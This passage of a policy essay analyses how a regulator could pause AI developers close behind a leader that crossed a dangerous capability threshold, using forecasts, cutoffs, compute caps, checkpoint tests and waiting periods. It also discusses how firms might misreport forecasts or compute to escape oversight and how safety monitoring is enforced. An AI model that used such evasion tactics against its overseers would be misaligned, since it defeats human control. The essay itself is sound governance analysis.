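Six months is two months, or two thirds of a standard deviation, after B's expected date, so under a bell curve B has a 75% chance of arriving by then. C has nearly a one-in-three chance of arriving within the window, even though its expected date is two months after the window ends. A regulator that compared only expected dates with the window would treat C as safe.

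The result depends heavily on the follower's speed. If B's speed halves, because a chip delivery fails and A stops selling the models B was distilling, its mean arrival time moves to eight months. Its chance of arriving within six months then falls to 0.25 if the standard deviation stays at three months, or to 0.37 if slower progress also doubles the standard deviation to six.

The same reasoning might let the regulator avoid binding C. If keeping A's model off the market moves C's mean arrival time to twelve months, with the standard deviation still at four, C's chance of arriving within six months drops from 0.31 to 0.07. That would remove most of the danger from C. But it depends on C getting a third of its speed from A, and no outsider knows that share for any real company.

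Poor information raises the estimated chance for distant followers and lowers it for near ones. If the regulator knows so little about D that the standard deviation of its forecast is nine months instead of five, D's chance rises from 0.12 to 0.25. If the standard deviation for B doubles from three months to six, B's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.63. D therefore has a reason to disclose information, but B has a reason to withhold it, which is another argument for making B produce the evidence.

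A bell curve only approximates B's real schedule. B will cross the threshold when a particular training run produces a strong enough model. Suppose one run finishes in March and the next in August, and the March model has a 60% chance of crossing. B's chance of arriving within six months is then 60%, whatever its average speed. If the regulator has the training schedule, it should use that instead of the curve and update the 60% when pretraining ends. Kaplan considers pretraining loss useful for this kind of forecast.

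The curve also gives B a 9% chance of having crossed before 1 January. This is possible, since B might have an internal model that nobody has tested. If evaluators test B's models and find that none had crossed by then, B's chance of crossing by July becomes 72%.

### When one model jumps ahead

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Until then, Anthropic's best models had gained about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the capability index. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that trend. Those points would have taken five months at the old rate, so a forecaster extending the trend would not have expected such a model until September.

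B is only 5 points behind A. A jump of that size would take B past the threshold as soon as its next model finished training, however carefully the regulator had estimated B's average rate of progress. B would then arrive more than three months earlier than forecast, an error of more than one standard deviation.

The jump also made Anthropic's speed hard to estimate. If the company's pace changed at Opus 4.5, then by Anthropic's figures it rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If the pace changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. A follower would close a 5-point gap in about two months at the lower of the two new rates, and in less than one month at the higher.

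Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only about one point above the old trend line. Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit from Mythos Preview's help with research, so its score isn't evidence of whether the faster pace would last. Until a second model confirms a jump, the regulator should widen the follower's range of forecast arrival dates but keep its estimated speed unchanged. The regulator can't wait long for confirmation, though, because B may need only one more model to cross the threshold.

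A more basic problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, where each extra degree is the same amount hotter. The true size of the jump is therefore uncertain, which is another reason to forecast dates instead, based on how long after the leader each follower has usually reached a given level.

### How accurate past forecasts were

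Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives several examples. In 2021, forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but progress was much faster than they expected. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did even worse. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems released in November 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25% within months.

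The paper is about the risks of AI and collects cases where AI advanced faster than expected, so a regulator can't use it to work out how often forecasts were roughly right. Developers do sometimes disappoint, as xAI did in April 2026, when its new model scored below an older one. But the paper's examples are a good reason to check whether a forecasting method tends to predict dates that are too late before trusting it.

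Forecasts can predict arrival too late because the trend has accelerated. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. A regulator still using the old rate would have expected B to close its 5-point gap in seven and a half months instead of four. With a six-month window, that mistake would put B's expected arrival outside the window instead of inside it.

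Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a good test for such mistakes. It fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

For a pause, the regulator should run the same kind of test on individual companies. It would pick a level that a leader has already passed, forecast when each follower would reach it using only information available on the day the leader did, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Google, for example, closed its apparent 6.3-month gap behind Claude Fable 5 in 2.7 months. Under a forecast with a mean of 6.3 months and a standard deviation of four, the chance of closing the gap at least that quickly would have been 18%, making the result a mild surprise. With a standard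 deviation of one and a half months, the chance would have been under 1%, and the regulator would have had good reason to think its forecast range was too narrow.

Even twenty past cases are only a rough test of the method. Suppose it gave the follower a 30% chance of crossing in time in each case. About six followers should have done so, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. The regulator could detect a badly wrong method this way, but not one that gave a 30% chance when the true chance was 40%.

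The public record has few good cases for testing forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data. Few records linked a system's computing power to its capabilities, new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale, and many of the repeated observations came from a few sources. A regulator that wants to test its forecasts would have to start keeping its own records well before any trigger.

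Much doubt remains even with access to a company's records. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared METR's uncertainty about what it meant. AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at Oxford, considers the error bars on quantitative estimates unacceptably large for some risks, and recommends working through scenarios for those instead. The regulator could list the ways D might arrive within six months, such as obtaining a leaked model or renting a much larger cluster, and look for signs of each.

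#### Forecasts of how many models to watch

Forecasts of computing power might seem more reliable, because chips are easier to count than capabilities. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed fixed limits on training computation. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small training runs in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

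| Training computation | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The top of each interval is about three times the bottom, even though errors about individual companies partly cancel out in an industry-wide total. Errors in a forecast about B alone can't cancel out this way, though the forecast covers only months instead of years.

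Kumar and Manning also expect a roughly steady number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year, to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. A limit tied to the largest run would therefore keep the list of companies to forecast short enough for the regulator to study each one. With a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations, more and more companies would have to prove that they are not close followers.

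But such a list could leave out dangerous developers. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. If a rival had trained a model with more than 10²⁷, a rule based on a factor of ten would have excluded some of the best models in the world. The regulator should add any developer with a high index score, whatever the size of its training runs.

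### What developers predict about themselves

B knows more than anyone else about when its next model will be ready, and the European Union already asks developers to forecast such dates. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a signatory sorts its models into risk tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on estimates made with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

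These estimates would need two changes before they could support a pause. Companies define their own tiers, so A's forecast and B's may refer to different capabilities. The regulator would have to name one threshold and ask every company about it. It should also ask each company for the dates by which it thinks it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching that threshold. With the invented figures, B's honest answers would be less than a week, four months and just under eight months after the trigger.

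Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts that companies make now. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but gives no dates for reaching the next tier. Any estimates would be in the full version.

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy was less formal. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the company's assessments included a prediction of whether a model would probably cross a threshold before the next round of tests. Such a prediction is easier to check than a forecast of a date years away, and closer to what a regulator needs to know about B.

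CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants in a taskforce of companies that signed the EU code also considered combining different companies' forecasts into one view of the industry. An average would help the Commission plan, but it would be no use for choosing whom to bind. If B, C and D forecast four, eight and twelve months, the average of eight would not show that B expects to arrive in four.

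#### The temptation to name a later date

If a forecast can bring a company under a pause, the company has a reason to report a later date than it expects. Suppose the regulator binds anyone with a 25% or greater chance of crossing within six months, and relies on the companies' own figures. To escape, B would have to claim a mean of just over eight months instead of four, a lie large enough for an evaluator to catch. C would have to add only three weeks to its honest estimate of eight months. Nobody could prove that C had cheated, because three weeks is well within the ordinary error of such a forecast.

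For companies near the cutoff, the regulator should therefore make its own forecasts, based on facts. B and C would hand over training schedules, chip orders and test results, and face penalties for hiding or falsifying them. Their own predictions would be a useful check, especially those they made before anyone expected a pause. The regulator could also compare these predictions with what the companies told investors, since companies have an incentive to tell investors that a better model is coming soon. A company that had done so would have difficulty persuading the regulator that the model was a year away.

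Scoring past predictions would help too. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If B believes its chance is 75%, its expected score is 0.19 if it reports 75% and 0.49 if it reports 20% to avoid the pause. But a poor score would worry B less than losing six months of training, unless the regulator also discounted B's next forecast because of it.

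A regulator can score a forecast only if the predicted event has a chance to happen. Once it binds B, nobody learns when B would have crossed the threshold. If it studied only the followers it left free, it would find firms it should have bound but not firms it bound wrongly. To check for both errors, it needs forecasts from ordinary times, when every company was still training.

### Setting the cutoff

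Let *p* be the chance that a follower will cross the threshold within the window, *W* the cost of wrongly binding it and *M* the cost of missing it. If the regulator binds the follower, it makes a mistake only if the follower would not have crossed, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it leaves the follower free, the expected cost is p × M. Binding is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)

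The right-hand side of the second inequality is the cutoff. It depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other:

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of the cost of a wrongly bound firm | Cutoff | Followers bound for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | B |
| 2 | 0.33 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | B and C |
| 10 | 0.09 | B, C and D |

If wrongly binding a firm and missing one are equally bad, the regulator binds only B. If a miss is three times as bad, the cutoff is 0.25 and the regulator also binds C, although C will probably turn out to have been wrongly bound. With the same cutoff and a ten-month pause, it would also bind D, whose chance of arriving rises to 0.34.

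The multiple is a political judgement about how dangerous the capability is, and a legislature should choose it before applying it to any particular company. Westover and Sheffield prefer false positives to false negatives when classifying research, but they don't say how many false positives they would accept. Someone who thinks a second dangerous model could cause a catastrophe might choose a hundred to one, which puts the cutoff at about 1% and requires almost every serious developer to stop. Someone who thinks the threshold is only an early warning might choose one to one.

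B's chance of 0.25 at half speed is almost on the cutoff for a multiple of three, so a small change in any input would decide whether it is bound. The choice of distribution also matters. A lognormal distribution, which rules out arrival before the trigger and has a longer tail of late dates, gives chances of 0.83, 0.35 and 0.06 with the same means and standard deviations. C would then be bound at a multiple of two, and D would not be bound at ten. The regulator should choose the method in advance, because afterwards each company will prefer the distribution that leaves it unbound.

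The formula counts only mistakes, but stopping B also does some harm when B would have crossed, because its customers wait longer for a better model. Including this harm would raise the cutoff. The formula also treats a miss in month one the same as a miss in month six. This matters less for comparing the three followers than one might expect, because on the invented figures each of them, if it crosses in time, does so on average two to three months before the window closes.

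### The chance that somebody still gets through

So far the regulator has considered each follower separately. But the first free developer to catch up with A ends the standstill, so it also needs the chance that at least one free follower arrives. If the followers' arrivals are independent, this is one minus the chance that none of them does. With only B bound, C and D are free:

1 − (1 − 0.31) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.39

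If the order binds only A, the pause has a 0.85 chance of failing. Adding B makes the largest difference, but the chance is still 0.4 if C is left free. Binding C as well lowers it to 0.12, because only D can then arrive.

If a second arrival did no further harm, binding C would help only if nobody else arrived first. On that assumption, with B bound and D free, binding C lowers the chance of an arrival by about 27 percentage points, and is justified if a miss is at least two and a half times as bad as wrongly binding a firm. If a foreign developer that the order can't reach also has an even chance of arriving, binding C lowers the chance of any arrival by only about 14 points, and a miss would have to be about five times as bad. In reality, a second dangerous model does further harm because it gives thieves another target and another company can misuse it, so the right multiple is somewhere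 between the simple formula's 2.2 and five.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A newly published method could speed up both C and D, and a chip shortage could slow both. In the extreme case, where they always run early or late together, D would arrive in time only if C did too. The pause would then fail less often, because the chance of at least one arrival would fall from 0.39 to C's own 0.31. But the chance that both arrive would rise from under 0.04 to 0.12.

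A mistake in the regulator's assumptions is worse, because it affects every follower at once. Suppose the regulator has used an outdated trend, and all the followers will arrive two months earlier than it expects. With only B bound, the chance that somebody gets through is 0.61 instead of 0.39. With B and C bound, it is 0.21 instead of 0.12. Multiplying the separate chances doesn't reveal the mistake, because each one contains it.

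The regulator can repeat the calculation at several plausible speeds and weight each result by how likely that speed is. If it thinks the two-month error is as likely as not, the chance of an arrival with only B bound is about 0.5. It should also revise every forecast whenever one company surprises it. If C released a far stronger model than expected in February, D's forecast arrival date should be earlier too, because D may already have whatever helped C.

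## Which training to stop and which to allow

Once the regulator has decided to bind B, or B and C, it has to say what they may still train. It can *freeze* each follower at the capability that follower has on the day of the trigger, or it can draw a *line* below the threshold and let every follower train up to it.

On the index used earlier, A scores 175, B 170, C 165 and D 160. Each gains 1.25 points a month while free to train. A has just crossed the threshold, so that is also at 175. The table shows where the four would stand after a six-month pause that binds A, B and C, either with a freeze or with a line at 172.5.

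| Developer | 1 January | 1 July, with a freeze | 1 July, with a line at 172.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| B | 170 | 170 | 172.5 |
| C | 165 | 165 | 172.5 |
| D (free) | 160 | 167.5 | 167.5 |

The freeze keeps A four months ahead of B and eight months ahead of C, so it gives A the least reason to hide a dangerous result. But the regulator freezes C and not D because it judged C more capable, so D overtakes C after four months and finishes two months ahead of it.

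With the line, B trains for two months and then stops. C trains for all six months and reaches the line just as the pause ends, so the order barely delays it. Both end the pause two months behind A, and B has lost its four-month lead over C. If the regulator raised the line towards 175, B would almost catch up with A, while C would not have time to pass 172.5.

A freeze also encourages B to rush. If B's managers expect a trigger in January, they have a reason to finish every run they can in December, because whatever they have built by then becomes their permitted level. Under a line, hurrying would not raise the limit. However, a freeze makes it easier to measure B's ability honestly. B wants to look weak when the regulator decides whom to bind, but strong when the regulator sets the level at which B must stay, so B gains less by hiding what its models can do if the regulator uses one score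 for both decisions.

### How far below the threshold

A line needs a margin, because a run that B aims at 172.5 may turn out stronger than anyone predicted. Suppose that results scatter around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, or two months of normal progress. The margin then depends on how large a chance of crossing the regulator will accept for a run aimed exactly at the line:

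| Accepted chance of crossing | Margin (points) | Line | Training left for B | Training left for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 | 172.5 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5% | 4.1 | 170.9 | 3 weeks | 4.7 months |
| 1% | 5.8 | 169.2 | none | 3.3 months |

In the last row, the line is below B's present level, so B is frozen. A jump of the size assumed there is plausible, since Claude Mythos Preview came out about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. A regulator that wants to be safe against such a jump has to freeze B under either method, so its choice between a freeze and a line only affects companies further back. The line is the better choice for C, because C can train for a little over three months, D doesn't overtake it, and the risk stays small. B will object that C ends up less than a month behind it.

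The 2.5 points are invented, and a regulator would have to estimate the real figure from each company's records of predicted and actual results for past runs. The accepted chance also applies to each run separately, so at 5% each, three runs aimed at the line would have a 14% chance of producing at least one dangerous model.

### Banning runs and testing them partway

The simplest way to freeze B is to forbid it to start specified runs, such as the large pretraining run it has planned for February. The regulator has to verify that B isn't doing a forbidden run on any computing cluster it owns or rents. Anthropic's delay to its next model shows that a developer can hold back a planned run. A and B both lose their next model, but A has a stronger current model to sell in the meantime.

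The ban should be worded to cover reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, and B needs only five more points to cross the threshold.

A ban on runs does not stop research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while other research continued. The delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. B's researchers would also keep testing ideas on small models, and B's first run after the pause would use what they had learned. The ban would keep B below the threshold while it lasted, which is what the pause on A requires, but it would add little delay after that.

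C needs a more flexible rule. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. The regulator could let C start its run but make it wait at agreed checkpoints until evaluators had tested the model. If the forecast for the finished model rose above the line, C would have to stop.

Checkpoints can cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but each stage needs different tests. A model partway through pretraining can do few of the things it will do after reinforcement learning, so ordinary tests would make it look harmless. Evaluators could instead use its loss to forecast the finished model's strength, as Kaplan suggests, and give a copy a short course of reinforcement learning to see how much it improves. During reinforcement learning, they could run the index tests directly.

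The tests also take time. If C's run lasts 90 days and evaluators need four days at each of five checkpoints, C's chips sit idle or do other work for 20 days. A has no comparable interruption because it isn't training. The tests have to be frequent enough that, between one test and the next, the model can't gain more than the margin, and that frequency could be determined only from C's own training logs.

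### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki proposed common limits for every frontier developer, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Developers would have to reach a concrete milestone before going past each limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the pace Cotra and Denain calculate for the months since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would have needed about a year and a half to reach 0.70. A margin based on the older trend would have been about seven times too small.

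A common limit holds back the leader, A, first, because A has to wait there while B catches up. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, has backed the idea and, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, says he hopes the whole field will agree to it. To enforce the limit on B, an evaluator would need a common test of loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily.

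They analyse a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least the next few months. This rule wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning, and they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. OpenAI's history supports this. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. B could do the same and cross the threshold in May with its loss unchanged. Pachocki's "other measurements" could prevent this if they included a limit on the finished model's index score, but OpenAI staff told critics that he wasn't yet making a specific proposal.

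Larsen and colleagues also worry about an *overhang*, a stock of better methods that companies have discovered but not used. Thieves could steal these methods, and a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. The three authors would prefer to limit work on pretraining methods too, but they support the proposal as it stands because even a temporary delay gains time and developers could amend the standard later.

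The overhang matters most on the day a pause on followers ends. A and B would both resume in July with six months of untried ideas, and their first new models could be far stronger than the old trend implies. Raising the permitted level in steps, with a test at each, would be safer than lifting every restriction on 1 July.

### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project has proposed keeping training legal but reducing the computing power available for it. Each frontier company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research with published results. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities, though the group assumes the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would.

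A later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would cap capabilities work directly. The cap covers training (both pretraining and reinforcement learning), experiments, generating and filtering data, and the company's own use of AI for any of these.

Dean and Larsen's illustrative company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities before any cap. If research speed follows Parrack's rough square-root relation, smaller shares would change the expected arrival dates as follows:

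| Share spent on capabilities | Research speed | B arrives after | C arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 0.56 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 15% | 0.48 | 8 months | 17 months |
| 10% (the 70% and 25% minimums, with spillover) | 0.40 | 10 months | 20 months |

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by about a year.

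Under the invented forecasts used earlier, a 15% cap would cut B's chance of crossing within six months from 0.75 to between 0.23 and 0.36, depending on how uncertain its slower progress was. Most of that range is above 0.25, so a regulator with that cutoff could not rely on the cap alone for B. C's chance would fall from 0.31 to about 0.1 or less, so the cap alone might be enough for C.

But a cap on the share of chips a company can use for training doesn't rule out any particular run. If B's chips could together perform 10²¹ operations a second, 5% of them would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. If B already has the methods and needs only one more run, it can cross the threshold under any of these caps. A percentage cap also allows more computation every time a company installs new chips, so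 the regulator would do better to fix the limit in absolute terms on the day of the trigger.

Verification is demanding. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used and who ran it, and classifies each as capabilities work or not. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work. An outside auditor then checks the report. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not hold up if companies were under strong pressure to misreport, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, the error could be larger than the 5% that the earlier minimums leave for capabilities work. A 15% cap on capabilities work would leave more room for such an error.

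The 70% minimum is harder on followers than on the leader. A has the best model on the market and can probably use 70% of its chips to serve customers. C may not find that many customers, and would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle. Dean and Larsen's cap is easier on C because it doesn't prescribe how the company uses the rest of its chips.

### Restricting the models that do the research

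AI Futures Project has also proposed that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier (a first guess) be allowed to help with AI research. On 1 January, A would have to use a model from the previous April or before, which at the usual pace would score about 164 instead of 175. B's own model of that age would score about 159, but if A had sold its April model, B could use that one instead, and A would lose all of its advantage in AI researchers.

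B could still carry out its spring run and cross the threshold in May, but the rule would bar it from using the May model for research until the following February. If the threshold concerns automated AI research, that removes much of the immediate danger from a follower that the pause misses, though not the danger of theft. The rule covers reinforcement learning as long as any further training gives the model a new finishing date. Otherwise, a company could greatly improve an old model and still call it nine months old.

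Amodei favours a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, and only for models with "significantly greater capabilities". In the passage Lifland quotes, an agency could lengthen it substantially. If B finished a dangerous model on 1 May, it could start using it for research on 30 June or 30 July, so even a 60-day wait would last almost to the end of a six-month pause. But a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none significant by itself. Reinforcement learning would suit this well. Lifland assumed, generously in his view, that the wait applied to every improvement, and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

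Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would cause a 37-day delay. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

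A wait of this kind barely restricts followers until they have built the model that the pause is meant to prevent. It restricts A from January and B from May at the earliest.

Auditors checking either rule would have to see how each company uses AI internally and decide which uses count as AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Reports on computing power would be necessary here too. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored chips.

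*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes an ideal policy that combines a cap on computing power, which slows research at once, with a rule about models, which has more effect later. A pause on followers could use the same combination. B would face a ban on any run expected to raise its score, plus a cap on research to keep it from building up a large overhang. C could train up to the line, with checkpoints and the same cap. The nine-month rule would apply to every frontier developer, including D, because it needs no forecast and limits the harm if a developer gets past the other restrictions.

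### Runs already under way

B may have started its main run in December and expect to finish in March. If the regulator estimates a 60% chance that this run will cross the threshold, B has to stop, but it can save the model and resume later, much as OpenAI did after its own short pause.

The order should also cover the last checkpoint B saved. B should not train it further, use it for research or give copies to anyone else, and should protect it as carefully as a finished model. Otherwise B could obey the order to stop pretraining and still turn the checkpoint into a dangerous model.

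B will argue hardest for an exception when a run is nearly complete. A compromise that let B finish pretraining and forbade only the reinforcement learning would leave B, and anyone who stole the model, needing only a little more training to reach the threshold throughout the pause. An exception makes sense only if evaluators expect the finished model to stay below the threshold even after all the later training its developer could give it. C's run might well qualify, and could continue from one checkpoint to the next.

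### Product updates and safety research

B's customers will still want bugs fixed, and B may need to retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests. Most such *fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model, is harmless, but the regulator can't exempt all fine-tuning because the same techniques can also make a model much more capable. It could instead allow any small update that leaves the model's index score where it was on 1 January.

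Evaluators must compare each update with the January model, not the previous version, because twelve updates that each added half a point would raise B's score by six points and take it past the threshold. Since a single index score can be wrong by two or three points, they should run both models on the same tasks, which removes much of the error. B could also train smaller and cheaper copies of its existing models, as long as they were no more capable than the originals.

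Deciding whether to exempt safety research is harder, because the pause is partly meant to make time for it, but much of it also improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count any work with some benefit to capabilities towards the cap, even if its main purpose was safety. AI Futures Project would prefer to make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company would then have little reason to hide capabilities research there, since it would fund the research alone and its competitors would also benefit. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if a company used it all for capabilities, and later raise it to perhaps 25%.

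If a pause binds B but not D, D can use whatever B publishes, and so can Chinese developers. AI Futures Project already allows exceptions to publication for sensitive code, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. During a pause, the regulator should widen these exceptions and let auditors see the withheld material. It should also allow safety experiments on the models B already has, but forbid B from training a new, stronger model, even if B says it needs one for safety research.

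### Sales to companies outside the pause

B can't use its unfinished model during the pause, but D might pay a great deal for it. If D bought a copy of B's best model, it would go from 160 to 170 at once and be four months from the threshold instead of twelve. Anyone who acquires the model, a saved checkpoint or the unpublished training methods behind it should therefore have to obey the same limits on training as B. B would have to notify the regulator before the sale, and the regulator would make a new forecast for D.

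Ordinary customers could keep using B's products, because writing software or answering questions with a model doesn't make the customer a developer. But if B sold its outputs as training data, D could distil B's model from them. AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data, because a restricted company could otherwise have a customer do part of its research. A pause on B should include both promises.

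B will also have idle chips to rent out. If D rented enough to double its research computing, the square-root relation suggests that it would arrive after about eight and a half months instead of twelve. D's expected arrival would still fall after the end of a six-month pause, but it would now fall before the end of a ten-month one. The regulator could let B rent chips freely to hospitals, universities or software companies, and require approval only for customers that train frontier models.

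## Whether it is fair to bind a firm on a forecast

Both B and C will object to the order. In the invented forecasts used earlier, B has a 75% chance of crossing the threshold within six months and C has a 31% chance. The regulator's cutoff is 25%, so the order binds both. They share several complaints, but C has the better case because it probably would not have crossed the threshold in those six months.

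### Stopping a firm that has done nothing wrong

Safety rules usually judge a business by its own conduct. A restaurant doesn't have to close because the inspector found rats next door. But B loses half a year of training because of something A built, even though B has broken no rule, nobody has found anything dangerous in its models, and it may even have taken more care than A.

The best reply is that the order restricts an activity without implying that the company has done anything wrong. Health officials similarly quarantine travellers exposed to an infection, although most will stay healthy, and nobody blames them for it. The order should therefore carry no fine, and the regulator should announce that B has broken no rule, because customers and investors may otherwise assume that it has.

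The order also depends more on B's own conduct than the restaurant comparison suggests, because B has reserved the chips and scheduled the run. The finding about A only shows what such a run can now produce.

B might answer that its safeguards are better than A's, so the same capability would be safe in its hands. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives a reason to doubt this. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If B has solved what the others haven't, it can say so when it asks to resume training.

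For B, I think—

though less clearly for C—these replies are enough. A 31% chance of infection would easily justify keeping a traveller at home for two weeks. Six months is another matter, so the case for binding C depends on how heavy the restrictions are and how soon they can end.

### A forecast that nobody can check

Of a hundred companies with C's forecast, about 69 would not have crossed the threshold in time. The order stops the training that would have shown whether C was one of them, so C can never prove that the regulator was wrong.

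If the regulator fails to bind a developer close behind the leader, the mistake will become public, but if it binds a firm wrongly, no one will see the mistake. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to bind too many firms. They can do this even with an honest forecasting method, by choosing cautious inputs.

The usual reply is that waiting for proof means waiting until the harm is possible. This is a good argument for stopping B's next run, which will probably take B past the threshold. It is a weaker argument for stopping C, because the regulator can let C train up to a limit below the threshold and test the model at checkpoints. C's own results would then gradually replace the forecast.

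Part of the objection remains even if the forecasting method has been tested on past cases. Those tests can show that the method works on average, but that doesn't make up for the harm to firm C if the forecast about it was wrong. The regulator can only keep the restriction short and pay for some of the damage.

### Firms with less to sell

A pause costs a company least if it earns plenty from its existing models. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* At that rate, a leader would take in more than $30 billion during a six-month pause. C may instead depend on money from investors who hope for a better model next year.

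The market already favours large companies. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) notes that competing at the frontier takes massive computing power, access to data and a tolerance for long losses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expects the industry to become less competitive over time. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that competition protects the country against technological surprises and against relying on a few similar systems.

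Critics of a slowdown fear it could consolidate the power of the frontier labs just as many others are trying to catch up, Allyn (2026) reports for NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He would rather see a research commons with enough resources to compete.

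According to Kahn, Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

A pause on followers would have a similar effect for D. If the order binds A, B and C for six months and D keeps training, D's lag behind A falls from twelve months to six. The critics' fear is therefore mistaken about companies too far behind to be bound, but it is justified for a company like C, which is close enough to be bound and may not earn enough to get through the pause comfortably. Exempting C because of its low revenue would not solve the problem, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

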